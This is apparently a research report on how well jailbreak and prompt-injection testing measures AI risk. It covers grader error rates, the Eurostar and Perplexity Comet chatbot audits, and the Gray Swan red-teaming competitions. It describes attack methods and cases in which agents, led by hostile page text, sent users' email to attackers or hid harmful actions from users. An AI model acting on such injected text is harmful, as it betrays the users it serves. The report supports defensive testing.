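
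### A 90% grader that nearly triples the rate

A grader that seems accurate can still greatly overstate how often attacks succeed. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed. The grader correctly labels 90% of the successes (its sensitivity) and 90% of the failures (its specificity). It finds 45 of the 50 successes but also counts 95 of the 950 failures as successes. The tool therefore reports 140 successes, a rate of 14%, when the true rate is 5%.

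Only 45 of the 140 reported successes (32%) are real. As with guard models, most positive results are false because real cases are rare. The grader's F1 on these 1,000 attempts is 0.47. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, it would be 0.90, well inside garak's top tier.

A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate. If p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the reported rate r is:

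r = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, that is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%.

According to garak's *Reporting*, the tool accounts for these error rates in its confidence intervals when they are available. Otherwise it calculates the intervals as if the detector were perfect, so an interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

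### Graders tested on replies to attacks

Automated graders can do well on ordinary text. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best grader marked open-ended answers at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, tested whether graders stay reliable when the replies come from models under attack.

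The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and sent them to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- **Direct prompting** sends the request unchanged, many times.
- **GCG** appends a string of characters chosen to make the model begin a compliant answer.
- **GCG-REINFORCE** does the same but also uses a grader's scores to choose the string.
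- **PAIR** has another model rewrite the prompt after each reply.
- **Best-of-N** makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions.

An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, flagged replies as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them.

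StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 replies, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful, so more than three quarters were false positives. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.

The researchers then tested four other graders: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a chart caption. On replies to direct prompts, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model.

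Changing the threshold would not have helped much. When JailJudge graded Llama's replies, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. This figure is the chance that the grader scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A majority vote would not be a reliable fix either, because on some requests nearly all the graders gave the same wrong verdict.

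### Why attacks confuse a grader

Developers usually train and validate graders on fluent text, but attacks can produce replies that are garbled, off-topic or half compliant. Each target model also has its own style. Grading difficulty depends on the kind of harm too, since subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. Earlier studies cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders respond more to malicious-sounding language than to usable harmful information.

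Some attacks select for the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, an attack that tries 10,000 versions of a request will produce about ten false successes, even if the model never complies. GCG-REINFORCE can exploit such mistakes more directly, by learning to elicit harmless replies that the grader flags.

The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the grader's precision on that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks stop at the first flagged reply, but the researchers also recommend collecting several for each request.

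The "coin flip" description applies to a difficult sample. StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the four graders would almost certainly have been more accurate on the full set of replies. The sample is still fair for judging reported successes, because every reported success is a reply that some grader flagged. But it can't be used to estimate how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, so the precision correction can only lower a success rate.

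### A grader that found no successes in 900 replies

Graders can also err in the opposite direction. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine kinds of attack and sent the resulting 900 prompts to Google's Gemma 3 12B. Eight language models then labelled each reply as a refusal, an evasion (a reply that neither refused nor gave usable harmful detail), compliance or gibberish. Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels as the reference but does not assume they are correct.

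| Grader | Replies labelled as compliance, out of 900 | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | reference |
| gpt-oss-120b | 161 | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 164 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 84.4% |

A tester using Llama 3.1 8B to grade the replies would have reported an attack success rate of zero, and one using Claude Opus 5 would have reported 19.9% for the same replies. Llama agreed with the reference labels on 78.0% of replies, but a program that labelled every reply a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%.

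The small graders mostly labelled compliant replies as evasions. The grading instructions mention fiction and educational overviews as forms of evasion, and several attacks are requests for the harmful answer in those forms. The small models seem to have reacted to the form, although the instructions were to judge substance instead. In a second set of 900 replies, from Qwen2.5-7B, the reference found 26 compliant answers presented as fiction. gpt-oss-20b recognised all 26 as compliant, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised none.

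Bin Safi's check requires no human labels. Testers publish how often each grader used each label, and a count of zero beside 180 evasions is an obvious warning. A more formal version first excludes graders that agree with the reference no more often than a program that gives every reply the reference's most common label. Then, if at least one grader gives a label to 10% or more of the replies, the check flags any grader that uses that label no more than a third as often as the grader that uses it second most often. Here gpt-oss-20b is second with 164, so the limit is about 55, and the check flags the three smallest models.

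The check detects disagreement, so it would miss an error that all the graders share. There may be such an error here, because in a small sample, human annotators' labels implied a compliance rate of 28.2% (95% interval 18.8% to 40.8%), compared with 14.9% for the reference on the same replies. Bin Safi also did not test classifiers trained specifically for grading, or graders limited to two labels. The study is a single-author preprint.

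### When the correction fails

The formula for the true rate depends on the grader's error rates for the attack in question, and the two studies suggest that these vary greatly. In the invented example, a new attack might also succeed 5% of the time but produce garbled replies that lower the grader's specificity to 80%. The tool would then report 45 real successes and 190 false ones, or 23.5%. A tester who still assumed a specificity of 90% would calculate a true rate of 16.9%, more than three times the actual rate.

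If specificity instead rises to 97%, the reported rate is about 7.4% and the corrected rate is −3.3%. Readers can tell something is wrong because a rate can't be negative, but 16.9% looks plausible.

The correction also becomes unstable as a grader's accuracy approaches chance. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (s) and specificity (c). At 57% accuracy, the formula's denominator, s + c − 1, is 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate. At 50%, the denominator is zero, and the true rate cannot be recovered from the reported one.

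Multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision avoids the division but has the same weakness. In the original example, this gives 14% × 32%, or 4.5%, which is nearly right. But precision depends on how often an attack succeeds. The same grader would have 90% precision on an attack that succeeds half the time, so precision measured on one attack cannot safely be used for another.

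The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies from every attack, including replies the grader did not flag. With 200 labels from the 1,000 attempts, a tester could estimate the 5% rate to within about 3 percentage points. A textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab covers prediction-powered inference, a method that combines such labels with the grader's verdicts on all the replies. Its basic form measures the grader's average error on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the grader's overall rate. In this example, this would widen the margin to about 4 points, because the grader is too inaccurate for its verdicts to help.

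### Why two attack success rates are seldom comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between unlike measurements. Promptfoo, the maker of another testing tool, estimates in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that different definitions of attack success can change the rate for an identical attack by 50 percentage points or more.

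| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Counting replies or goals | Five goals, each reached by one reply in five, give 20% by reply and 100% by goal |
| Number of retries | An independent 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% after 392 attempts |
| Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words | Raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed the refusal rate for plain harmful requests by 2 to 5 points in Bin Safi's tests |
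| System prompt | A chatbot told to discuss only banking may refuse requests that the bare model answers |
| Source of the harmful requests | Models did not refuse 58.1% of attacks based on one benchmark and 42.8% of those based on another |
| Grader | The same 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B gave rates from 1.0% to 24.8% |

garak deals with the first two choices by reporting a figure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a success. If c of a prompt's n replies were successes, hit@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in five replies gives 20% for k = 1, 40% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 5. The tool averages these values over all prompts.

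Hit@5, which counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any of five replies, is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it also magnifies grader errors. If a model never complies and a grader with 90% specificity makes independent errors, the expected hit@5 is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. In practice, errors on similar replies are probably correlated, which would lower this figure.

Even two reports from the same tool may not be comparable. garak's *FAQ* warns against comparing scores from different probes and answers "No" to the question of whether the results are scientifically valid. garak also rates each result against a group of recent models, so updating the group changes the rating even if the target stays the same. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* permits comparisons of the single overall score only between runs with the same version and configuration. The document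 calls relying on that score instead of the full report "a security risk".

### Where automation helps, and where it doesn't

Automated tools are best at repeating a test after an update. If the attacks and settings stay the same, a moderately inaccurate grader can still show that something has changed. With the 90% grader, a rise in the true rate from 5% to 10% appears as a smaller rise, from 14% to 18%. The comparison works only if the update doesn't alter the model's style enough to change the grader's error rates.

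The tools also run far more tests than a person could. One garak run can send thousands of prompts, and PyRIT can pursue hundreds of objectives. Because garak saves every prompt, reply and score, testers can regrade an old run when they find a better grader, and reviewers can check whether the reported successes are real.

A scanner's fixed probes cover only kinds of attack that have already been described, so someone has to write a new probe whenever a new kind appears. An adaptive search can find new wordings, but only within the methods and goals its developers gave it. In the twelve-defence study, human participants succeeded in scenarios where the automated search failed, though they had many more attempts.

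Graders also lack business context unless a tester supplies it. For example, a toxicity detector would pass a polite reply in which a chatbot grants a customer an unauthorised refund. To catch this, the tester has to know the refund policy and write a breach of it as a test objective.

Attacks that cross several systems are even harder. If hostile text in a supplier's document makes an agent email a confidential file, the harm may not appear in the agent's final reply. PyRIT can connect several targets, but a person has to work out which systems to connect and what counts as a breach. Microsoft also provides CoPyRIT, a separate interface for attacking systems by hand.

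## Human testing of deployed systems: a chatbot and a public competition

Manual testing can find faults that no existing probe covers, including faults in the software that connects a guardrail to its model. In 2025, Ross Donald of the British security firm Pen Test Partners found several faults in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the Channel Tunnel train operator. The guardrail checked each new message, but the software around it let unchecked text reach the model.

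### Four faults in Eurostar's chatbot

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Pen Test Partners found the faults during routine testing. Eurostar did not commission the test. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's published account at length.

The chatbot's web page sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every new message. Messages that passed the guardrail could carry a cryptographic signature, a code that lets the server confirm they passed. But the server verified only the latest message's signature. It gave the earlier messages to the model as trusted context, although the user could change them in the browser.

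Once past the guardrail, Donald used prompt injection to make the model disclose its name and system prompt. The model wrote its answers in HTML, the markup language of web pages, so that it could link to help articles, and Donald found that the page rendered this HTML without removing anything dangerous. He had the model return only harmless examples, but an attacker could have used the same fault to insert a phishing link or a malicious script.

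The server also accepted made-up IDs for conversations and messages. Donald thinks an attacker might have combined this with the markup fault to run a script in another customer's chat, but he didn't test the full attack.

### Harm shown and harm supposed

Donald did not reach any other customer's data. Eurostar says the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts, so no data was at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The blogger mldangelo, who works for the testing-tool company Promptfoo, objects that Pen Test Partners did not show a crossed security boundary or concrete harm. He argues that several of the findings depend on what could happen if the chatbot had more capabilities.

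He is right about the harm. But Eurostar had installed a guardrail to keep certain text away from the model, and Donald proved that a user could get around it. That is a valid finding, even if the guardrail was protecting very little at the time. The fault would become serious if Eurostar let the chatbot handle bookings without fixing it.

A similar fault in Lenovo's customer service chatbot could have done more harm. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, researchers combined prompt injection with unsafe markup in the chatbot. An attacker could have stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Lenovo has since repaired the fault.

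### Six months from report to publication

Donald reported the faults by email on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but got no answer to either message, according to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*. On 7 July the firm's managing partner contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, and on 31 July he learned that Eurostar had no record of the report. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* explains that Eurostar had lost it while moving to a new reporting system. During the exchange with the managing partner, the head of security suggested that some people would regard the approach as blackmail.

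Pen Test Partners published its account on 22 December. It isn't clear how complete the repair was. Willing reports that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar "fully fixed every issue". Briefly mentions only "some" repairs. An outside tester usually can't determine whether a repair is complete, because the company controls the code and doesn't have to explain what it changed.

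### Faults that can be fixed, and a tendency that can only be reduced

Three of the four Eurostar findings are faults in ordinary software. A developer can make the server verify every signature, reject identifiers it did not issue, and strip dangerous markup from answers. Each repair has a definite test. For example, if the server still rejects an altered message after the next update, the signature check still works.

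Deutsche Telekom's *The chatbot as exploit* describes how the company's testers found a fault in chatbot software made by Rasa in early 2025. The software loaded parts of its model in an unsafe way, which let an attacker run code on the server and take it over. The testers sent Rasa a demonstration and discussed possible solutions. Rasa then wrote a patch, which the testers verified before its release.

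The remaining Eurostar finding, that an attacker could use hostile text to make the model disclose its instructions, has no equivalent repair. Eurostar can close the route around the guardrail, but an attacker can still put hostile text in the latest message. The chance that the attack succeeds then depends on how often the guardrail misses such text and how often the model follows it. Developers can lower both rates, but even if the old attack fails in a retest, a reworded one might still succeed.

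The two kinds of fault often occur together. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested customer service chatbots that could email a transcript of the conversation. Some didn't properly check who was asking, so he could make them send what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own address. The inadequate identity check is an ordinary fault. The other fault is the model's tendency to write such a message when asked, which does much less harm if the software sends transcripts only to the verified customer.

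The testing firm cirosec (2026) reports that organisations with advanced AI features consistently neglect basic web security. SRLabs, another testing firm, says in *AI Security*, a page selling its tests, that the easiest way into AI systems has been an ordinary mistake, such as an account with too many privileges. It also argues that prompt injection does damage only if the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. A tester can verify that an operator has removed one of these three conditions, even though the model remains as easy to mislead.

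### A commissioned audit of Perplexity's browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet has an assistant that can read the page a user is visiting and operate the browser for them. Trail of Bits carried out the audit in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

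The testers began with a threat model. They divided the system into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools could move data between them. From this they identified an especially dangerous situation, in which the assistant reads pages written by strangers while the user is logged in to private accounts.

They then used four techniques to disguise hostile text as a security check, a system message, a request from the user or instructions for summarising a page. In all five attacks they describe, when a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, the assistant took email from the user's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker.

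| | Eurostar's chatbot | Perplexity's Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the test | The testers | Perplexity |
| Stage of the product | In public use | Before launch |
| Assumed attacker | A user of the chatbot | The owner of a page that a user asks Comet to summarise |
| Worst result shown | Guardrail bypassed and system prompt disclosed | Private email sent to the attacker |
| Published | December 2025 | February 2026 |

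The Comet result is much more serious because the victim is an innocent user and the testers demonstrated the whole attack. Trail of Bits also worked closely with Perplexity, which uninvited testers cannot do. But Trail of Bits doesn't disclose how long the audit took or whether its testers could read the source code, so readers can't judge how hard the attacks were to find. It also doesn't disclose how often each attack worked.

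Trail of Bits makes five recommendations to companies that build AI into products:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Keep system instructions, user input and outside content at separate levels of trust.
- Test regularly against a library of prompt injection techniques.
- Give the agent only the permissions it needs.
- Validate and monitor AI input as one would other untrusted input.

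A company can check fairly easily whether it has followed the advice on permissions. Separating instructions from outside content is harder because the model still receives both as one sequence of text.

The account quotes Perplexity's security lead as saying that the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch. Yet a month after Comet's debut, according to Tom's Hardware, the browser maker Brave announced that the released product was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Brave's report of the work, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, also describes the company's plans for a similar assistant, which gave Brave a commercial interest in the result. Brave demonstrated that hostile text in a Reddit post could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account.

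Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* reports that Brave could still exploit the fault weeks after Perplexity claimed to have fixed it, while Perplexity maintained that the fix had worked. In October 2025, according to PPC Land, Brave found that barely visible text in screenshots could also be used for an attack. These findings don't prove that the audit was poor or that Perplexity ignored it, because Perplexity may have blocked every attack that Trail of Bits reported and still left the assistant vulnerable to hostile text in other forms.

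### Nearly 2,000 people against 22 models

Participants in a public competition can try many more variations of an attack than a single team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, and UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules in simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged the results first, and government experts decided appeals.

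*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a follow-up on newer models. The follow-up covered only indirect prompt injection and set a harder goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it.

| | 2025 competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
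| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average and direct ones in 5.7%, which suggests that the models were much worse at resisting hostile text in a document than in a user's message. The rate for both types combined was 12.7%, well above the 3.4% in the table, probably because one session could include many attempts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one competition's sessions with the other's attempts would see a large improvement that may not exist.

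In the follow-up, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the ranking, and Claude in 13. More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored similarly on a test of advanced science, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

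Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. The rates may be an upper bound with respect to attackers' knowledge, but not their skill, because they average good attempts with bad ones. The 4.7% quoted earlier for a single attempt on the same model is about nine times the competition rate. That figure comes from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

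The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters, so the results apply to models rather than complete products. The difference can be large. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8 reduced an automated attacker's success rate per attempt from 7.03% to 2.09% in a coding environment.

### How far attacks transfer

Zou and colleagues also tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses. One template, in which only the harmful request changed, produced violations in 45% to 58% of the scenarios tested on three Gemini models, and in 33% on two models from other developers.

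For the follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues re-sent 2,679 successful attacks to every model. These succeeded 53% of the time against the open model Qwen3 VL but only 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at rates of 44% to 81% against the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude. With only 44 attacks, each of those rates has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the difference between the two directions of transfer.

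Jain and colleagues found a transfer rate of only 12% between strong models. This fits this pattern, because the average transfer rate depends heavily on which models supply the attacks and which receive them. A tester who collects attacks from a weak model will make a strong one look safer than it is. Attacks that have beaten the strongest available model make a better test set, though there are fewer of them and they are more dangerous to publish.

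The most widely applicable attack in the follow-up was a single template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that operators need defences in the surrounding system as well as better-trained models. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, helped with the analysis. Its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also suggests that widely applicable attacks exploit weaknesses that the models share.

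### Results on models released since

Newer models have improved unevenly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites a benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model of that generation, was 20.0%, almost unchanged from its predecessor's 20.8%.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. In the benchmark that Schneier cites, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, ahead of Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection: 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. The tests must differ in their attacks, scenarios or number of attempts, and a buyer choosing among the three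 models needs to know which test is closer to the planned use.

### What limits a manual test

Time matters most when successful attacks are rare. A tester as good as the average participant in the follow-up who made 20 independent attempts would find nothing 90% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.995^20) and 17% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.915^20). Twenty failures are therefore only about five times as likely against Claude Opus 4.5, even though each attempt is 17 times as likely to succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

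Skill varies widely between testers. De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends without an automated scanner. In the follow-up competition, a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one person produced the widely applicable template. A client who hires two competent testers for a week may not get anyone this skilled, and cannot easily tell beforehand.

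Access determines what testers can look for. Donald had to extract the system prompt himself. A client could have provided it on the first day, along with the tool definitions and server logs, leaving more time for harder problems. Testers can also use logs to tell whether a filter blocked a failed attack, the model refused it or the software never delivered it, since all three can look the same from outside.

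Successful attacks are hard to reproduce because a model's replies vary. When Dziemian and colleagues sent successful attacks again to the same models, many failed. ActiveFence's *Perplexing*, another account of testing Comet, reports that the same input drew different replies in later conversations, possibly because the browser remembered or stored earlier answers, so the testers had to change their method. One of Trail of Bits' attacks worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent. A client who retypes an attack and sees it fail may therefore wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

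Findings also become outdated when the model changes. Trail of Bits published its account ten months after the audit, and by then Perplexity had released Comet and responded to at least two further reports. In the follow-up's transfer test, the stored attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but the comparison overstates the difference because some of the attacks were developed against the older model and none against the newer one.

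### What a short report means

A report can list few findings because the system is strong or because the test was weak. Suppose half of all chatbots have a serious fault, a thorough test finds it 90% of the time, and a hurried test finds it 30% of the time. If neither test finds a fault, their reports could be identical, but the chance that the chatbot has a serious fault is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, after the thorough test alone and 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%, after the hurried test alone.

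Testers can also examine the wrong layer of a system without noticing. TrustedSec, a security firm, warns that wrongly formatted messages can cause this mistake. If the server rejects every malformed message, the log fills with failed attacks that never reached the model.

The number of findings is a poor measure of either the system or the test, and a long report can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Four findings on Eurostar's chatbot were weaker evidence of danger to customers than one outcome on Comet. A tester can also make any system look bad by counting every rewording of an attack as a separate finding.

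One remedy is to have the same testers attack another system. In the follow-up competition, similar numbers of people attacked most of the models without knowing the models' names. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario but failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37, so weak attackers are unlikely to explain those failures. A client who commissions a test of one chatbot has no such comparison, but could plant a few known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find.

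## A NIST scientist's argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

Participants broke every model in both public competitions, but no number of successful attacks can show that a perfect defence is impossible. A mathematical proof could, and Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, claims to supply one in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). The peer-reviewed magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in its May–June issue.

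In its announcement of 9 June, NIST quotes him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST concludes from the proof that developers should monitor and update guardrails continuously rather than treat security as a job they can finish before release. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim as an established result a day later.

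The advice is good, but the proof does not establish the claim. The objections below are new analysis. Non-exhaustive web searches in October 2026 found no published criticism of the proof and no reply from Vassilev to any. The objections apply to the second version of the preprint, Vassilev (2025). The journal text may differ, since Vassilev claims in the preprint's abstract to extend a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, and the journal abstract doesn't mention Gödel.

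### Gödel's theorem in Chaitin's form

In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules that includes arithmetic and that a machine can check leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns how short a program that describes a text can be.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of the letter A have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million letters chosen at random almost certainly have no description much shorter than the text itself. Producing one short program that outputs x is enough to show that K(x) is small, but showing that K(x) is large requires ruling out every short program, including those that run for a very long time before they output anything.

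Chaitin proved that for any fixed checker that accepts only true statements, there is a number n for which the checker can't confirm that K(x) > n for any particular string x, even though K(x) > n for all but finitely many strings.

### Theorem 2, step by step

Vassilev treats guardrails as checkers. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to Theorem 2, every checker leaves some truth unconfirmed, whatever proof it receives. The argument runs as follows:

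1. Take all the prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless text to the longest one would give a longer one.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so infinitely many blocked prompts have no program that short.
3. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some prompt x has K(x) > n. The program then outputs x.
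4. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. When n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program shorter than n bits, and the accepted statement would be false. The checker accepts only truths, so the search never ends, and the true statements from step 2 remain unconfirmed.

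Suppose the search program takes 100,000 bits, not counting n, and storing n = 1,000,000 takes another 20. If the program output a prompt, that prompt would have a description of 100,020 bits, even though the checker had just confirmed that the prompt has no description of a million bits or fewer.

From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system produce forbidden output.

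### Where the conclusion outruns the theorem

The unprovable statement is about a prompt's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it), not about whether the prompt breaks the policy. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement a checker might judge, but the proof never uses it, and a guardrail can block a prompt without computing its Kolmogorov complexity.

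For example, suppose a crude policy forbids all prompts that contain the word "bomb". Theorem 2 holds here, because for a large enough n no checker can confirm that any of these prompts has K(x) > n. But a keyword rule still blocks all of them, even though there are infinitely many.

The proof also covers the wrong prompts. By definition, the policy already blocks every prompt in the set, so none of them has evaded anything. Adding prompts that the policy ought to block but the guardrails miss would create another problem. The program in step 3 has to go through the set, so it would need a way to tell which prompts belong in the set, and a developer could use the same method as a perfect filter.

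Searching all possible prompts avoids this difficulty. Vassilev does this in Theorem 4, which is about truths in general that an AI system can't verify, and the same proof works there without any policy. The proof of Theorem 2 therefore doesn't need the policy.

Two simple counterexamples also contradict the claim as NIST words it. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is robust, and so is one that admits only a hundred prompts, each with a fixed answer that the developer has reviewed. Neither would leave a chatbot useful, so a theorem about useful guardrails would have to require that they let most harmless prompts through, and Theorem 2 does not.

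Vassilev criticises earlier impossibility results for their strong assumptions. He calls his own results the most general because they assume only that AI systems work by computation. They need so few assumptions because they have little to do with guardrails.

### Prompts of limited length

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, though far too many to test. Vassilev covers this case in Theorem 3, whose proof has two branches.

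In one branch of the argument, programs of n bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt, so the statement K(x) > n is false for each of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't confirm the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, and a good checker shouldn't confirm a false one.

In the other case, at least one blocked prompt has no program that short, and the argument about the search program applies again. That argument works only if n can grow until the search program is much shorter than n bits. When prompt length is limited, n can't grow that freely, because a program can always output a prompt by containing it word for word. No prompt's complexity is therefore much greater than its length.

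A million tokens, at the preprint's average of four characters each, come to about 32 million bits. The search program has to contain the checker, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, or 4,000 times as much. The search program is then longer than n, so there is no contradiction. The argument might still work for a small proof-checking program, but Theorem 3 is supposed to hold for any checker. In principle, a gigantic checker could store every true statement of the form K(x) > n about prompts of limited length, because there are only finitely many such statements.

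Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, names Vassilev's paper as an inspiration, and his argument has a similar gap. Hasan proves that, for large n, no fixed verifier can prove both that an AI system's action complies with a policy and that the record of the action has a complexity above n. He then concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant action with a complex record. This doesn't follow, because a verifier might be able to prove that an action complies without being able to prove that its record is complex. For example, if the policy is a speed limit, a simple program can check compliance by reading the speed from each record, however complex the rest of the record is.

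### Programs whose behaviour no filter can predict

Perfect filters may still be impossible for other reasons. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that must judge a program by what it does, such as a malware filter. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Such a filter must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all.

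*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, there is no such number. To certify the program as safe, a filter would have to prove the conjecture. Watching the program run would eventually reveal a violation if there were one, but it could never prove that the program is safe.

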